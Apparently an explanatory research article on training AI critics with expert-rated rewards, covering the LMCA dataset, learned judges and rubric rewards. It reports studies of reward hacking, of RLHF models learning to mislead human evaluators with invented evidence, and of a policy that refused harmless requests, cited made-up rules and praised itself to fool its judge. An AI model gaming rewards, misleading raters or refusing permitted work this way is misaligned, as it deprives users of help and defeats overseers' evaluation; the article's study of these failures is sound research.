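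A rater might give the checkability critique of the honesty proposal a centrality of 1 and a strength of 0.8, for a product of 0.8. The knowledge critique also attacks the core of the proposal, but its strength is 0, so its product is 0. The sample-size critique is right about the margin of error, so its strength is 1, but its centrality might be only 0.1 because the sample size matters little to the proposal. Raters are not allowed to lower the score because the author could easily run a larger test. When a position proposes a method or experiment with a loophole, they give full credit for pointing it out, even if a small change would close it.

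Under several rules, raters give no credit for objections that a critic could make to almost any position. A critique that says only that the position doesn't justify its claims should generally get 0. A critique gains no strength from appealing to what most philosophers think, or from making a point that is "priced in", meaning that anyone who would write the position already knows it. One example is the bare remark that a policy might have downsides. If the position is ambiguous, raters mostly use the plausible reading on which the critique does worst.

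A critic rewarded only on the product of the rubric's strength and centrality scores would do best to list every objection it could think of, because adding bad objections to a good one usually leaves the product unchanged. A critique that is 90% wrong keeps full credit for its one correct argument. The overall score is a better candidate for the reward because it starts from the product and then accounts for errors, clarity and padding. A perfect refutation in a critique that is unclear and full of errors might get 0.5 overall instead of 1.

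Cooper and colleagues use only the product of strength and centrality because raters often disagree about how to divide the credit between them. Suppose a critique of approval voting, in which people can vote for as many candidates as they like, correctly says that the system fails some criterion but wrongly says that the criterion is essential. One rater may see a weak attack on a central claim and give a centrality of 1 and a strength of 0.1. Another may see a successful attack on a minor claim and give a centrality of 0.1 and a strength of 1, so both products are 0.1. Something similar happened with a real critique of approval voting. Emery Cooper gave it a centrality of 0.50 and a strength of 0.67, while Lukas Finnveden gave it 0.34 and 0.94. Their products were 0.335 and 0.320, and both gave it 0.35 overall.

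### Measuring a model against the experts

To test a model as a judge, Cooper and colleagues have it rate the same critiques as the experts and compare the scores. Their main measure in 2025 was the weighted pairwise ranking error, which compares how the model and the expert order each pair of critiques of the same position. The penalty is zero if the orders match, the difference between the expert's two scores if they are reversed, and half that difference if there is a tie. The penalties are averaged over the pairs for each position, then over all positions.

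Suppose an expert gives the checkability critique 0.80 overall, the sample-size critique 0.10 and the knowledge critique 0.05. In the same order, Model A gives them 0.60, 0.20 and 0.70, rating the knowledge critique highest, and Model B gives them 0.90, 0.10 and 0.20.

| Pair | Expert's difference | Cost for model A | Cost for model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkability and sample size | 0.70 | 0 | 0 |
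| Checkability and knowledge | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Sample size and knowledge | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Average | | 0.267 | 0.017 |

Without the weights, model A would get two of the three pairs wrong and model B one of the three, which makes model B look much worse than it is, because its only mistake is on two poor critiques that the expert could barely tell apart.

A simpler measure, such as the average squared difference between scores, would depend heavily on whether a model's ratings are about as high on average as those in this dataset. The average overall score is a little over 0.3, and only a few leading models had a lower squared error than always guessing that average would.

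### A bad critique that a model rated at 0.9

One example in the dataset concerns the gap between "is" and "ought", the idea that purely factual premises can't establish a moral conclusion. The position text presents a short argument meant to bridge the gap. The first premise is that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and the second is that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true. The conclusion is that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline. The argument is valid, and both premises look like statements of fact.

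Two of the critiques begin with the same sentence, which accepts that the argument is valid but not that it bridges the gap. They differ on which premise is the problem. In the first critique, it is the first premise, which supposedly already contains an "ought". This is wrong, because the premise only reports what somebody believes. Someone who thought all morality was nonsense could accept it without contradiction, just as someone can accept that a child believes in ghosts. In the other critique, the problem is the second premise. For the argument to work, that premise has to imply the moral claim that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks they ought to do.

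Three experts gave the critique of the first premise overall scores of 0.00, 0.00 and 0.05, and the critique of the second premise 0.95, 1.00 and 1.00. Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in 2025, gave the critique of the first premise 0.9 overall, with 0.9 for strength and 1.0 for correctness. The model wrote that the premise describes a belief and is "grammatically descriptive", which was enough to reject the critique, but it then concluded that the premise "smuggles in normative content". Cooper and colleagues list this among the model's largest mistakes, but they consider the kind of failure fairly typical: the model reaches a wrong conclusion without much reasoning. Putting examples in the prompt made models reason more thoroughly and prevented some of these failures, but not all.

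Both critiques correctly conclude that the argument fails, so a reward for the right verdict would score them equally. They differ in the reasons they give, and the experts could recognise the faulty reason and explain what was wrong with it. If Claude Opus 4 supplied the reward instead, a critic would get 0.9 for the faulty critique and could gain at most 0.1 more by finding the real flaw.

### How far the experts agree

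When the position and critique are short, an expert takes about 5 to 15 minutes to rate one critique. That is fast enough to build a dataset but too slow to provide rewards during training. One training step might use eight critiques of each of 64 texts. At ten minutes per critique, an expert would need about 85 hours to rate them all, and training takes hundreds of steps. Developers who want to use expert judgement as a reward therefore need a faster way to predict it, and the usefulness of those predictions is limited by the usefulness of the ratings they are based on.

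Cooper and colleagues tested the ratings on a validation set of 52 critiques of 19 positions. Four people rated all 52, a fifth rated the first 43 and a sixth the first 23. They first rated the critiques without seeing each other's scores. They then discussed their differences and revised their ratings, over seven to eight hours in two meetings and some more time in writing. They were told to change a score only because of a point about the critique itself, not just because others disagreed.

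The comparison uses a second measure, the average gap between two sets of ratings. The overall score normally accounts for half of this measure and the other scores for the rest, with strength and centrality again combined.

| Ratings | Average gap from the panel's final mean |
|---|---|
| Individual experts before discussion | 0.081 to 0.127 |
| Individual experts after discussion | 0.058 to 0.069 |
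| GPT-5, the best model tested | 0.169 |

This comparison somewhat favors the experts, because the mean consists of their own revised scores, while GPT-5 had no part in the discussion. A fairer test compares the other experts and GPT-5 with Emery Cooper's first ratings. On the 209 critiques that Caspar Oesterheld also rated, the average gap from Cooper's ratings was 0.139 for Oesterheld and 0.208 for GPT-5. For two other raters, the gaps were 0.151 and 0.159, compared with 0.211 and 0.204 for GPT-5 on the same critiques. GPT-5 was roughly 30% to 50% further from Cooper than the other experts were.

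Emery Cooper double-checked most of her ratings on the validation set before seeing the other raters' scores, and her gap from the panel's eventual mean fell from 0.123 to 0.077. Most of her movement towards the others came before she had heard from them. This suggests that many of the initial differences were oversights, and it counts against the explanation that raters agreed after discussion simply because some gave in. She also had ratings from the best models, but felt that they added little to what a second look had already given her. The mean includes her own final scores, so some of the convergence is built in.

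Raters most often disagreed widely because they read the position or the critique differently, or because they had different views on how much detail a critique needs to count as a refutation. Sometimes they disagreed about whether a line of argument was right. Large differences in correctness ratings often came from bad estimates of how much of the critique was true, and were easy to settle. In one case, raters held opposite views on whether a critique's conclusion was true but largely agreed on how strong the critique was, which is the kind of result the project's main thesis predicts.

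Vague critiques caused a problem because a critique may hint at a good objection without quite making it, and a generous rater who sees the objection fills in the missing argument. Cooper and colleagues found that models sometimes make a correct point, seemingly by accident, and then show in the next sentence that they haven't understood it. Rewarding a critic with such generous ratings would train it to hint at objections and leave the reader to supply the reasoning.

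Discussion reduced the vast majority of large disagreements to at most 0.3 between any two raters, which is still a wide gap on a scale from 0 to 1. For strength scores between about 0.2 and 0.8, raters sometimes couldn't find a concrete reason for differences of less than 0.3. Near the ends of the scale, even a difference between 0.01 and 0.1 usually had an identifiable cause. Expert ratings therefore separate spurious critiques from good ones better than they rank passable ones. Reinforcement learning compares critiques within a group, so if all eight critiques of a text are middling, much of what the policy learns from the expert's ranking may be noise.

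Three disagreements remained large. In one, the raters still found each other's readings of the text implausible. Another was over a critique of the position that lack of money doesn't make people less free, because only active interference by others can do that. The critique compares someone born without legs with someone whose government removes their legs at birth. Both live under the same constraint, it argues, so it seems odd to call only the second person unfree. Four raters gave this critique 0.35, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.78, depending largely on how compelling they found the comparison.

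In the last case, about ethnic segregation, the position was that the state should make every residential district match the country's ethnic proportions, moving households if necessary. The critique replied that people have a right to choose where and with whom they live, and that planners shouldn't override it. The raters scored the critique 0.13, 0.40, 0.45 and 0.70 because they disagreed about how far the position already took this objection into account. A critic that learned from the lowest scorer would stop raising such objections, while one that learned from the highest would raise them often.

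### What a small panel can show

Emery Cooper rated 946 of the 951 critiques in the 2025 version, while the next most active rater, Oesterheld, rated 211. By August 2026, Cooper had rated all but 16 of 1,461 critiques, according to Cooper and colleagues. The dataset then held 2,140 ratings in total, so more than half of the critiques had only one rating. A model that matches these ratings has therefore learned mostly to agree with one careful rater.

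The four main raters also all work for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and they developed the rubric and dataset themselves. *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (2025), a survey of datasets that score the quality of arguments, found that raters often lack social diversity and that the datasets include little information about them. According to the survey, this promotes bias in the datasets and in models trained on them. LMCA is more open, since it names its raters and keeps their separate scores, but its panel is still narrow.

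A panel like this can show that trained readers can apply a demanding rubric in much the same way and catch plausible mistakes like the one about Aunt Dahlia, but not that philosophers with a different background would give similar scores. One position in the dataset argues that selecting a deaf embryo in fertility treatment is morally similar to deafening a newborn. The critique relies on the person-affecting view, on which an act is wrong only if it makes some particular person worse off. Many people find this view intuitive, but it has well-known problems. The raters had to decide whether to hold those problems against the critique, and they didn't always agree. Other experts might share a different way of judging such cases and be just as consistent with each other. Cooper and colleagues accept that choosing different raters might have changed their results.

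Two details of the procedure may also make agreement look closer than it is. The raters wrote some of the critiques themselves, and their long critiques have a distinctive style and are almost always strong, while models' critiques are disproportionately weak. The raters didn't see who had written a critique, but they could often tell when a model had. Cooper and colleagues suspect that a model could therefore score well by recognising styles, without following the arguments.

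Emery Cooper also rechecked the ratings where she disagreed most with the strongest models. This probably fixed real mistakes, but she had less reason to recheck cases where she and the models made the same mistake. Any changes would therefore bring her ratings closer to the models', unless she moved even further away on a second look.

### How closely models match the ratings

In the 2025 paper, GPT-5 had the lowest weighted pairwise ranking error, 0.080, followed by OpenAI's o3-pro with 0.083 and Claude Opus 4.1 with 0.090. Random ratings scored 0.173, and a few of the smallest models did no better. The test covered 856 pairs of critiques. Each model's margin of error was about 0.016 or more, so the order of the top three is uncertain. Newer and larger models generally did better, while extended reasoning before the rating made little difference.

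The 2026 figures can't be compared with these because they use a different measure. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes the LMCA score as the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the experts' average overall ratings, multiplied by 100. A model that matched the experts' average ratings exactly would score 100, but because those ratings contain noise, Cooper and colleagues estimate from the agreement between raters that even an ideal judge would score about 85.

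They combine LMCA with two other tests in the Conceptual Reasoning Index. LMCA counts for 60% of the index. Another 20% comes from ACCoRD, which checks whether a model's beliefs and preferences are logically consistent. For example, a model shouldn't think that two things are more likely to be true together than one of them is alone. The remaining 20% comes from DTBench, a set of 407 multiple-choice questions about decision theory. If an ideal model scores 85 on LMCA and 100 on the other two, its index score is:

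0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91

On August 10, 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had the highest index score, 73.6, with a margin of error of 2.1. Because the index includes the other two tests, this score gives only a lower limit on how well the model rates critiques. Perfect scores on ACCoRD and DTBench would contribute 40 points, so at least 33.6 points came from LMCA, which corresponds to an LMCA score of at least 56. The model's LMCA score is probably higher, since Cooper and colleagues report that the best models are still well below the ceiling on ACCoRD too. Index scores had risen in a roughly straight line since late 2024, and Cooper and colleagues loosely expected LMCA to start saturating around August 2027.

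A high correlation with expert ratings may be less useful for training than it sounds. A model can achieve one by telling a weak critique of one text from a strong critique of another, or a typical model-written critique from an expert's. Group-based training requires comparing critiques of the same text that were all written by the same policy and are often similar in style and quality. The older ranking error was closer to this task because it compared only critiques of the same position, but its data was limited because few positions had a good spread of strong and weak critiques.

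Models can also use the dataset to rate new critiques. Cooper and colleagues have one model write a fourth critique of a text that already has three. They show a second model the rubric, the three earlier critiques and their expert ratings, and ask it to rate the new one. They report that its ratings are fairly accurate. A developer could use such ratings as a reward, or fine-tune a judge on the expert ratings, as *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* does.

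### What happens when a model trains against the ratings

None of the critiques behind these figures came from a model trained to convince the raters. To find hard cases, Cooper and colleagues had models generate many critiques and had their best model judges rate them. They then added critiques on which the judges disagreed and some that the judges rated highly, correctly or not. This process selects for critiques that fool models, but nothing comparable selected for critiques that fool the experts. Experts may therefore accept spurious critiques more often once a critic has trained on their approval.

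The best-known attempt to measure this effect on real people is *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). It examined reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on a reward that imitates people's ratings. The tasks had known answers, so people's approval could be compared with correctness. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens, or several thousand words, and argued for its choice. A person then had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, the model wrote programs, and people had ten minutes to judge each one and could run it on their own inputs. The evaluators were 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience, and they earned more when they judged correctly.

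The models had about seven billion parameters, which was small even in 2024. For the reading questions, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models. One was trained on people's evaluations of similar answers and arguments, and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the outputs of two models. For programs, the reward was 1 if the program passed its two simplest unit tests. They chose this test because their evaluators mostly checked programs with a few simple tests.

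| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, evaluations of similar answers | 6.0 | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, while correctness barely changed. In the first case, the evaluators were wrong more often than if they had guessed between the two answers. They hadn't become careless, since they used the full three minutes on the reading questions both before and after the models' training, and spent slightly longer on the programs after it. The trained models invented more believable evidence, including statistics, and kept their arguments for wrong answers consistent. Before training, the models' arguments had often started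 with one answer and ended with the other, which made the errors easier to spot. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness itself, the models became more accurate, and their wrong outputs misled people far less often.

Later work has cast serious doubt on these results. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) examined the code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and argue that major bugs may explain much of the effect, by making the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. They corrected the problems in one of the three set-ups and found no evidence for the original claims, but they say their evidence is not comprehensive because they did not rerun the other two. A participant in a separate forum discussion, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, reports that Wen defends the original set-up as realistic, but disagrees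 with that view.

The programming result also needs caution because the reward was designed to resemble the evaluators' own checks, so a model that learned to pass simple tests would naturally pass theirs. The result shows what happens when a reward has the same blind spot as a reviewer, but it is weaker evidence on whether a reward based on fuller judgements would have the same effect.

The 2024 figures are therefore a poor guide to how much a critic would learn to mislead its raters. The experts who rated LMCA also had short texts, no strict time limit and a rubric that warns against common tricks, so they should be harder to fool than someone with three minutes and a long passage. To find out how much harder, researchers would have to train a critic on predicted expert scores and have the experts rate its critiques at several points during training, without knowing which critiques came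 from later rounds. If the predicted scores kept rising while the experts' scores fell, the critic would be exploiting the predictor. If both rose, the critiques might have improved or the experts might have been misled. Planted flaws or a second panel with more time could help show which.

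## Training a model to stand in for the expert

Experts rate critiques too slowly to score everything a critic writes during training. Developers can instead train a model to predict the expert's verdict and use the prediction as the reward. Each prediction takes little compute, but the critic then learns to write critiques that the model scores highly, and the expert may not agree with those scores. Some designs use the expert's scores, others use written assessments, and others use only texts that the expert wrote.

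### A judge that answers with one digit

*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* (2026) uses only scores. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen 3.6-27B, a 27-billion-parameter model, on the expert ratings in LMCA. The judge takes a position and a critique as input and outputs a single digit from 0 to 9.

Models tested on LMCA normally reason in writing before they rate a critique, and testers average several attempts because the ratings vary. Doing this for every reward takes a lot of compute. Training a model to reason this way is also hard, because experts would have to write out good reasoning for each critique, and LMCA contains mostly bare scores. If the model instead answers with a single digit and no reasoning, the researchers can average the possible digits, weighted by the probability the model gives to each. If it gives 50% to 6, 30% to 7 and 20% to 8, the rating is 6.7. The same critique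 always gets the same rating. Before any training, leaving out the reasoning raised Qwen's ranking error only slightly, from 0.100 to 0.108. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, the error rose from 0.050 to 0.065.

The researchers trained the judge to match a bell curve (a Gaussian) centred on the expert's rating. If that rating corresponds to 3 and the curve has a standard deviation of one digit, the target is about 40% for 3, 24% each for 2 and 4, and 5% each for 1 and 5. This allows for the expert's uncertainty, since the loss is much smaller for a judge that answers 4 than for one that answers 9. If the researchers had only pushed the weighted average towards the expert's score, the judge could have predicted a middling score by giving 50% to 0 and 50% to 9, which averages 4.5 but gives no probability to the digits in between.

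The researchers split the data into training and test sets in five ways and trained a judge on each split for three passes through the training data. All five judges ranked unseen critiques better than the untrained model did. They closed about half the gap between that model and Claude Opus 4.8, which reasoned in writing and had three attempts at each critique. Longer training produced a much larger improvement in the one split where they tried it.

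| Ranking error on split 4 | Untrained | 3 epochs | 12 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.111 | 0.076 | 0.053 |
| Mandarin translation | 0.098 | 0.084 | 0.055 |

The three-epoch judge learned from 343 critiques and the twelve-epoch judge from only 262, because the researchers set some of its training data aside for validation. Even so few ratings can halve the error. The researchers conclude that the model could already evaluate arguments much better than its answers showed.

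Most of the improvement came from scoring bad critiques more accurately. One test set contained 100 critiques that the expert had rated 0.1 or lower, 58 written by models and 42 by people. Before training, Qwen gave 29% of the model-written critiques and 10% of the human-written ones a score of 0.9 or more. After training, it gave none of them a score that high. Qwen may have been scoring fluent, confident prose as good argument. The data may also exaggerate the difference between model-written and human-written critiques, because LMCA deliberately includes some model-written critiques that other judge models had overrated.

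The trained judge might have learned little more than to distrust prose that sounds like a model's, the shortcut Cooper and colleagues warned about. This would improve the judge's results on LMCA but would be useless for training a critic, because every critique in training comes from the same model. The judge would mark them all down equally and leave their ranking unchanged.

To test for such shortcuts, the researchers had the judge rate reworded critiques and Mandarin translations. If it had memorised the wording of good and bad critiques, its advantage over the untrained model should have disappeared. The judge kept its advantage on reworded critiques in all five splits, but in Mandarin it did worse than the untrained model on two of them. The researchers suspect that three epochs of training were too few, and a judge trained for twelve epochs did well in Mandarin. But they trained that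 judge on a split that had not shown this problem, so they have not tested the explanation on the two splits that had.

These tests make it unlikely that the judge relies on particular phrases, but it could still rely on cues that survive rewording, such as a critique's length or the kind of objection it makes. A judge can also be consistently wrong about an argument however it is worded. Before training, Qwen gave reworded critiques almost the same ratings as the originals, even though it badly overrated many worthless ones.

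### What happens when a policy trains against a learned judge

The researchers in this study did not train a critic against the judge. They call this the natural next step and expect reward hacking to be a major challenge. The closest available experiment suggests they are right. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained judges that also output a score from 0 to 9 without reasoning, and also used the weighted average as the reward. The tasks were general user requests. A larger model, gpt-oss-120b, took the expert's place, supplying about 164,000 ratings to train the judges and later scoring the policies.

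Most policies eventually earned close to the maximum of 9 from the judge they trained against. The larger model's scores rose at first and then fell, and every run ended in severe reward hacking. The judges ranged from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Larger ones allowed a higher peak and delayed the decline, but none prevented it.

Liu and colleagues also trained judges that reason before they score. Some learned from the larger model's written reasoning and others only from its scores. The table shows how closely each judge agreed with the larger model on a fixed set of answers, where 100 is perfect agreement.

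| Judge | Agreement | Result of training a policy against it |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters, score only | 87.8 | The larger model's scores eventually fell |
| 4 billion, reasons first, learned from the larger model's reasoning | 85.9 | The larger model's scores kept rising |
| 4 billion, reasons first, learned from scores only | 85.1 | The policy earned high scores only from its own judge |

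Agreement on a fixed set is a poor predictor of how a judge holds up in training. The 14-billion-parameter judge had the highest agreement of the three and still failed. The two smaller judges agreed with the larger model about equally often but had very different effects. The ranking errors for the conceptual judge were also measured on a fixed set, so they may not predict how it would hold up in training either.

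The one apparent success was the policy trained against the 4-billion-parameter judge that had learned from the larger model's reasoning. Liu and colleagues inspected 100 of its outputs and found that in all of them the policy refused harmless requests, cited invented rules against them and praised its own answer. The larger model still rated these outputs highly, even after the researchers rewrote its instructions to target the trick. The policy also beat a standard comparison model about 90% of the time on a creative writing benchmark, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. Yang, Guo and colleagues had detected over-optimisation in medical answers by having a stronger model regrade them, but that check would have missed the problem here.

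A person would notice such a crude trick at once, but a critic might find subtler ones, depending on what its judge overvalues. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to favour apologies, which the policy exploited until training collapsed. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), researchers rewarded a model only for surface features of legal writing, and its accuracy on yes-or-no legal questions fell from 50% to 7% while its reward kept rising. Guessing would have scored about 50%, so the model had mostly stopped giving usable answers. The researchers wrote the scoring rule by hand, so the result shows the danger of rewarding style but not how much a judge trained on expert ratings depends on style.

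### Updating the judge during training

A learned judge is trained only on the kinds of critiques that experts rated before the critic's training began. As the critic changes, it writes critiques unlike those, and the judge's errors matter more. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) measured a similar effect on questions with known answers. They trained judges to pick the correct answer from a pair written by the same model, using pairs from older, weaker models. On mathematics problems, every judge did worse when the answers came from newer, stronger models. Retraining on the newer answers helped each time, and the retrained judges mostly remained good at judging the older ones.

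This suggests pausing training from time to time to collect fresh expert ratings. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested this over four rounds, using a larger reward model in place of human raters. Over-optimisation shrank each round, but the gains levelled off after about three rounds and some over-optimisation remained. Training each new reward model on the ratings from all rounds worked far better than using only the latest ones. The policy models had at most 410 million parameters, so the size of the effect may not carry over to current systems.

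Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, tried this approach on a task close to criticising research. Claude Haiku 4.5 received a proposal for alignment research and had to write a 1,000-word plan for the best first experiment. The experiment had to take about a week, and the plan had to be detailed enough to carry out without further decisions. The roughly 360 proposals came from two training programmes for alignment researchers. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, played the expert. It wrote a report on each plan's strengths and weaknesses and scored the plan from 0 to 100, where 50 meant a plan that a median alignment researcher might write.

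Another copy of Haiku acted as the cheap judge, or proxy. In the version that changes only the proxy's instructions, training works as follows:

1. Train the policy against the proxy for 50 steps.
2. Have the expert score about 100 new plans.
3. If the expert's scores haven't clearly fallen, continue training.
4. If they have, stop, collect fresh feedback from the expert and use it to rewrite the proxy's instructions before continuing.

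Ye and Benton found over-optimisation difficult to reverse, so it is important to stop promptly. In the other version, they fine-tuned the proxy on the expert's written assessments and updated it at fixed intervals. They also tested both versions on short stories, with Qwen3-8B as the writer and proxy and Claude Opus 4.1 as the expert.

They report the results as the performance gap recovered, which compares training on the proxy with training directly on the expert's scores:

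gap recovered = (score with proxy − starting score) / (score with expert − starting score)

For experiment plans, training directly on the expert's scores added 18 points. Haiku gained about 7 of those points with an unmodified proxy, or 39% of the gap between no training and training on the expert's scores, provided that Ye and Benton stopped training before the expert's scores fell. For stories, the full gap was 39 points.

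| Proxy | Experiment plans | Short stories |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 39% (7 points) | 8% (3 points) |
| Given better instructions or examples | about 35% (6 points) | up to 35% (14 points) |
| Fine-tuned on written assessments | 100% (18 points) | 80% to 100% (31 to 39 points) |

Better instructions helped the weaker Qwen model but not Haiku, perhaps because Haiku was already a fairly good grader. Fine-tuning recovered the whole gap for experiment plans with about a tenth as many expert assessments as direct training. Fresh feedback mattered in the story experiments. When Ye and Benton restarted training from the original model, proxies from the second and third rounds of feedback recovered the full gap, but the first-round proxy, which had learned only from stories by the untrained model, did not.

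A tenth of the usual number still takes a lot of expert time. The smaller of the two fine-tuning runs for experiment plans began with 3,000 expert assessments, more than all the ratings in LMCA, and added 1,500 at each update. At ten minutes each, the first 3,000 would take one person 500 hours. A detailed report on a 1,000-word plan would probably take longer than rating a short critique.

Ye and Benton also asked whether a developer can predict which proxies will work. Suppose one step of training makes each output more or less likely in proportion to how far the proxy scores it above or below its group's average, which is called its advantage. The expert's average score should then change in proportion to:

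average of (expert's score × proxy's advantage)

For example, if the expert scores four plans 70, 60, 50 and 40, and the proxy's advantages for them are +1, 0, +1 and −2, the average product is (70 + 0 + 50 − 80)/4 = 10, so the expert's score should rise, although the proxy overrates the third plan. If the advantages were −2, +1, 0 and +1, the average would be −10 and the score should fall. A proxy can therefore be useful even if it's often wrong, as long as it agrees with the expert on average.

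In practice, the estimate was too optimistic, usually predicting a rise even when the expert's scores were falling. Ye and Benton suggest that this is partly because quality can collapse suddenly, for instance when outputs become incoherent or far too long. Agreement between proxy and expert also declined during training. This agreement was still useful for choosing between proxies made in the same way, but measuring it cleanly took about a thousand expert assessments.

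### Why written feedback worked better than scores

In the story experiments, Ye and Benton also trained a proxy on the expert's scores alone, using as many examples as in their largest fine-tuning run. The policy over-optimised against it within 200 steps of every update. It took much longer to over-optimise against proxies that learned from the expert's written assessments. A proxy that learned only from the expert's comments did as well as one that had both comments and scores.

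A likely reason is that a score comes without an explanation. If the expert gives the knowledge critique of the honesty proposal 0.05, a judge could conclude that the critique is too short, too confident or about the wrong topic. If the expert comments that the researchers had already chosen questions the model can answer, that identifies the mistake and leaves much less room for such guesses.

However, the proxy trained on assessments also writes out its reasoning before it scores a story, and the proxy trained on scores doesn't, so this comparison can't separate the effect of the training data from the effect of reasoning first. In Liu and colleagues' results, judges that reasoned first but had learned only from scores still failed, so reasoning alone doesn't seem to be enough. Learning from the larger model's reasoning did make a difference, but the policy then found outputs that fooled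 the larger model as well.

This worry also applies to the conceptual judge, which was trained on scores alone and gives no reasons. But a few hundred ratings were enough to improve it, whereas Ye and Benton's proxies for stories at first agreed less with the expert when trained on a small number of written assessments. Ye and Benton recommend starting with a large batch. A developer with a small panel of experts may therefore have enough data to train only the kind of judge that is easiest to exploit. This could be tested by having the LMCA raters explain each score in a sentence or two, then comparing judges trained with and without the explanations.

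All of Ye and Benton's scores come from models. They chose an expert more capable than the policy, to imitate human experts training a less capable model, and they acknowledge that using a model as the expert is a simplification. Recovering 100% of the gap means that Claude Opus 4.5 scored the policy's plans as highly as if the policy had been trained directly on that model's scores. If direct training partly taught the policy to get high scores from Opus 4.5 with plans that only look rigorous, the 18 points would include that effect, and a perfect proxy would reproduce it. Haiku and Opus come from the same developer, so they may well miss the same flaws. Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice, on two tasks.

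### Learning from texts that experts wrote

Developers may have many good texts by experts but no ratings. *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) uses such texts to train a policy and a judge against each other, in a method called RARO. The policy answers a question. The judge, called a critic in the paper, sees this answer next to an expert's answer to the same question and has to pick the expert's. The policy earns a reward when the judge picks the wrong one. One model plays both roles.

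The judge may also declare a tie. In the mathematics experiments, it received a reward of 1 for picking the expert's answer, 0.55 for a tie and 0 for picking the policy's answer, so its best strategy was to pick an answer only when it was more than 55% sure. The policy received 1 if the judge picked its answer as the expert's and 0.6 for a tie. Without ties, a judge comparing the expert with an equally good policy could only guess, and the rewards would be random.

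Cai and colleagues tested the method on arithmetic puzzles, harder mathematics and poetry. GPT-5 wrote the "expert" solutions to the puzzles, and the poems came from the Poetry Foundation, a literary organisation. The poetry scores are how often GPT-5 picked the policy's poem over the original.

| Task and policy size | Imitating expert answers directly | RARO | Training with a verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
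| Arithmetic puzzles, 1.5 billion parameters | 40.7% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
| Mathematics, 7 billion | 42.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |
| Poetry, 7 billion | 5.9% | 25.0% | None available |

On the puzzles, the method came close to training with a verifier, although nothing in training checked the answers. But the policy also cycled through tricks to exploit the judge, returning to old ones once the judge no longer detected them, and in one test this eventually made training collapse. Cai and colleagues dealt with this by drawing half of the judge's comparisons from the policy's earlier answers. Training on mathematics was then stable, but the rewards for poetry still went up and down.

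The same method could train a critic if experts had written critiques of the same position texts. But the judge gets the same reward whether it recognises the expert by a sound argument or by a favourite phrase, so it will tend to use whichever difference between the two texts is easiest to detect.

In mathematics, the judge usually decides by correctness. In one example, it had to choose between two answers to an integral, each only a few symbols long, so there was almost no style to go by. It solved the integral itself, got π and chose the answer that matched. When it compared two poems about death, it wrote several vague paragraphs and preferred the poem with "a more static and inventive feeling". Cai and colleagues say that the judge's preferences are hard to summarise and can change greatly during training.

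A judge could often recognise the experts' long critiques in LMCA by their style, without following the argument. A critic trained against that judge would first learn to write like the experts. Once the styles matched, the judge would have to rely on some other difference, which might be validity. A developer could try to speed this up by having another model reword both critiques before the judge sees them. The two critiques of the argument about Aunt Dahlia are an example of a useful comparison, because they begin with the same sentence and differ mainly in which premise they fault.

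Even a judge that follows the arguments perfectly is rewarded for identifying the expert's critique rather than any good critique. If the expert attacked the honesty proposal with the checkability critique and the policy found a different fatal flaw, the judge could get full reward by recognising the expert's usual line of attack, and the policy would get none for finding the flaw.

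## Training experiments with rubric rewards

A rubric lists what a good output should contain or avoid, which leaves a judge with less to infer than if it learned only from scores. During training, a model called the verifier decides whether an output meets each criterion, and a formula turns its verdicts into a reward. Most of the experiments reward answers to medical or scientific questions, and one rewards research plans. Only two reward critiques, one by Kim and colleagues and one by Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) in *EnGRICH*. Neither trained a critic of philosophical arguments or research proposals.

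### How a rubric becomes a reward

People, models or both together can write the criteria in a rubric. Physicians wrote them for HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations that developers use to test models. Because experts' time is expensive, developers often have a model write a separate rubric for each question. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave a model each question with a reference answer and had it list 7 to 20 criteria, each labelled as essential, important, optional or a pitfall. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) also surveys methods in which people and models write the rubric together.

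The verifier usually gives a yes-or-no verdict on each criterion. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, have it mark every criterion separately, so that a good impression on one doesn't influence the next. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, combine the verdicts like this:

reward = (weight of desirable criteria met + weight of undesirable criteria avoided) / total weight

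Undesirable features have negative weights, and the formula adds the absolute values of these weights. The table applies a simple rubric to the knowledge critique, the mistaken objection that the honesty proposal's test measures what the model knows.

| Criterion | Weight | Lenient verifier | Strict verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names a specific claim | 2 | Yes: 2 | Yes: 2 |
| Shows why the claim fails | 3 | Yes: 3 | No: 0 |
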